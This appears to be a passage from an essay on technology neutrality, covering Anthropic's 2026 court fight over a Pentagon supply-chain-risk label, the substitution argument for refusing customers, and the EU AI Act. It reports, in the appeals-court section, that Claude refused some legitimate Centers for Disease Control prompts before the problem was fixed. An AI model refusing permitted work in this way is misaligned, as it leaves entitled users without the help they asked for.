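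The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But the Pentagon's argument supports buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs.

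### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision that Congress enacted after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
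| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | None once a model is deployed | Continuing, because it trains each new version |
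| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its main fear, that Anthropic could access and disable deployed models. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was a lack of trust, based largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin also noted that a Pentagon official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

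The appeals court relied on a much broader definition of risk. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. In one such case in 2025, according to the San Francisco ruling, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

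The other main piece of evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Pentagon officials said this made them doubt that the software would keep working. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The majority still thought the dispute had given the Pentagon reason to be unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

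Anthropic also argued that it had no switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Good intentions didn't matter either, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

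Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that day that a rehearing was likely, because since 2018 the full court had overturned three major rulings that had favoured the government. The designation under the 2018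 law stands in the meantime.

### Influence as a security risk

The appeals court found that the Pentagon had enough support for treating Anthropic's influence over its own model as a risk. It did not find that Claude was dangerous. The ruling bears on neutrality because the Pentagon wanted an instrument in the instrumentalist's sense, a means whose ends the government alone would choose, yet its case depended on Claude not being one. The majority described how Anthropic trains Claude to respect values such as privacy and political freedom, and treated this training as one way the company restricts what Claude does.

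A defender of the neutrality thesis could answer that the court was concerned with reliability. A rifle that sometimes fails to fire is a bad rifle, whatever the reason, and we can say so without attributing values to it. This fairly describes the Pentagon's interest, but it doesn't explain why Claude would refuse some tasks and not others. To explain that, we have to mention what Anthropic was trying to protect.

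Buying a different model doesn't remove this kind of influence, because every developer decides what its model learns and which requests it declines, and will decide again for the next version. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas raised the concern at the hearing in May that Claude is unpredictable, while the government's lawyer emphasised trust and the prospect of new "red lines". Opacity is common to all such models, so a concern about it applies to every supplier. A concern about red lines applies to suppliers that announce them, and a company that quietly trained the same refusals into its model might avoid attention until the model refused something.

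The ruling therefore gives developers that want military customers a reason to drop such restrictions or to be less open about them. It applies only to what the federal government buys, so companies can still impose terms on private customers. But a general model usually has both government and private customers, and a developer might prefer to train one version acceptable to both.

Koenig and Rone (2026), in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?*, place conflicts like this in a wider pattern in which governments and companies deliberately shape the values of AI systems and use the values of their own and other people's systems to send political signals. In his statement of 27 February, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "ideological whims", while Anthropic, by refusing, signalled to customers and employees what sort of company it was. Neither side's rhetoric is good evidence of what Claude does.

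### "Someone else will supply it"

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide the Pentagon with AI. Anthropic can seem to have given up a great deal of money without preventing anything.

Recent cyberattacks offer more evidence of substitution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models, which let them avoid hosted services, or with illicitly resold access to other companies' models, which hid them from the developer. The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in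 kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

This shows that refusing a customer doesn't reliably deny them the capability. It doesn't show that refusing has no effect, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if the best hosted models had helped everyone. The effect of a refusal is the difference between two outcomes:

effect of refusing = harm with the developer's model − harm with whatever people use instead

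Suppose 100 attackers each carry out one successful attack a month using a hosted model, and the company closes their accounts.

| Invented figures: what the attackers do next | Successful attacks in the following year |
|---|---|
| All 100 switch at once to an equally good model | 1,200 |
| 80 switch at once, 10 switch after six months and 10 give up; the new model is equally good | 1,020 |
| The same, but attacks with the new model succeed half as often | 510 |

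In the last row, 90 of the 100 attackers find a substitute, yet closing the accounts prevents 690 of 1,200 attacks. Refusing to supply a capability can therefore be worthwhile even when almost every user can find another supplier. A substitute makes refusal pointless only if it is about as good, as cheap and as quick to obtain as the original.

Object detectors come close to meeting those conditions, so Redmon's withdrawal probably changed little. A detector is small and free, and many groups can build one. Leading language models meet the conditions less well because few companies can afford to build one. But those companies lose influence over later use as open models improve. A user who dislikes Llama's terms can already choose DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose licence permits any use.

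The Pentagon's case is somewhere in between. The Pentagon had other willing suppliers, but its officials allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude. In April 2026, while the lawsuits continued, the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. That suggests the alternatives could not fully replace Anthropic's models for every purpose. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented or delayed any autonomous weapon or surveillance programme.

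Delay is most useful when someone uses the time to reduce the harm. A six-month delay gives a software company time to fix a weakness that attackers would have exploited, but it does little for people who will be watched by a camera network for the next 20 years. A refusal can also open a use to public debate. Before the dispute, few people outside the Pentagon and its suppliers probably knew what military AI contracts allowed, and two courts have now described the terms in detail.

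Restricting access can also make misuse harder to see. An attacker with a hosted account leaves records that the company can study and report. If the company closes the account, the attacker may switch to an open model on a private computer, where nobody else can see the prompts. If the attacker would immediately find an equally good alternative, the company might learn more by watching for a while before closing the account, though it would then be knowingly serving an attacker.

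Some people would refuse even if refusing made no difference. Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) describes George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he declines, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept leaves out the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions. Amodei's statement that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience" appeals to a similar idea. But conscience gives a company a better reason to stay out of something than to claim it prevented it, and a developer that wants to protect people should be clear about whether it is preventing a use or only declining to take part.

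### Models and uses in the AI Act

A law can restrict all suppliers at once, which answers the substitution argument within the law's territory. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses.

Under the rules for models, a developer must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish their models under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic" risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of models powerful enough to pose such risks must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they have published the weights. These duties apply before anyone knows how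 a particular customer will use the model.

The other rules mostly do not depend on how general the model is. The Act bans a few practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also lists high-risk uses, including many in hiring and policing, for which the supplier of the finished system must manage risks and provide for human oversight. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, and the first will apply from December 2027.

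The object detector YOLOv3 is almost certainly not a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, so its publication would trigger none of the duties on models. But if a police force combined it with face recognition to identify people at a station, the rules on uses would apply to the resulting system. The rules on uses resemble the instrumentalist's advice to regulate what people do with a tool, while the rules for the largest models rest on the assumption that some capabilities need attention before anyone has chosen a use.

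The Act also gives legal force to something like van de Poel's use plan. It defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the supplier writes in its instructions and advertising, and organisations that deploy a high-risk system must follow those instructions. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's legal duties, so the Act treats repurposing much as van de Poel treats redesign.

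The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and leaves them to member states. A European developer that wanted to keep its model out of autonomous weapons would have to rely on its contract, as Anthropic did.
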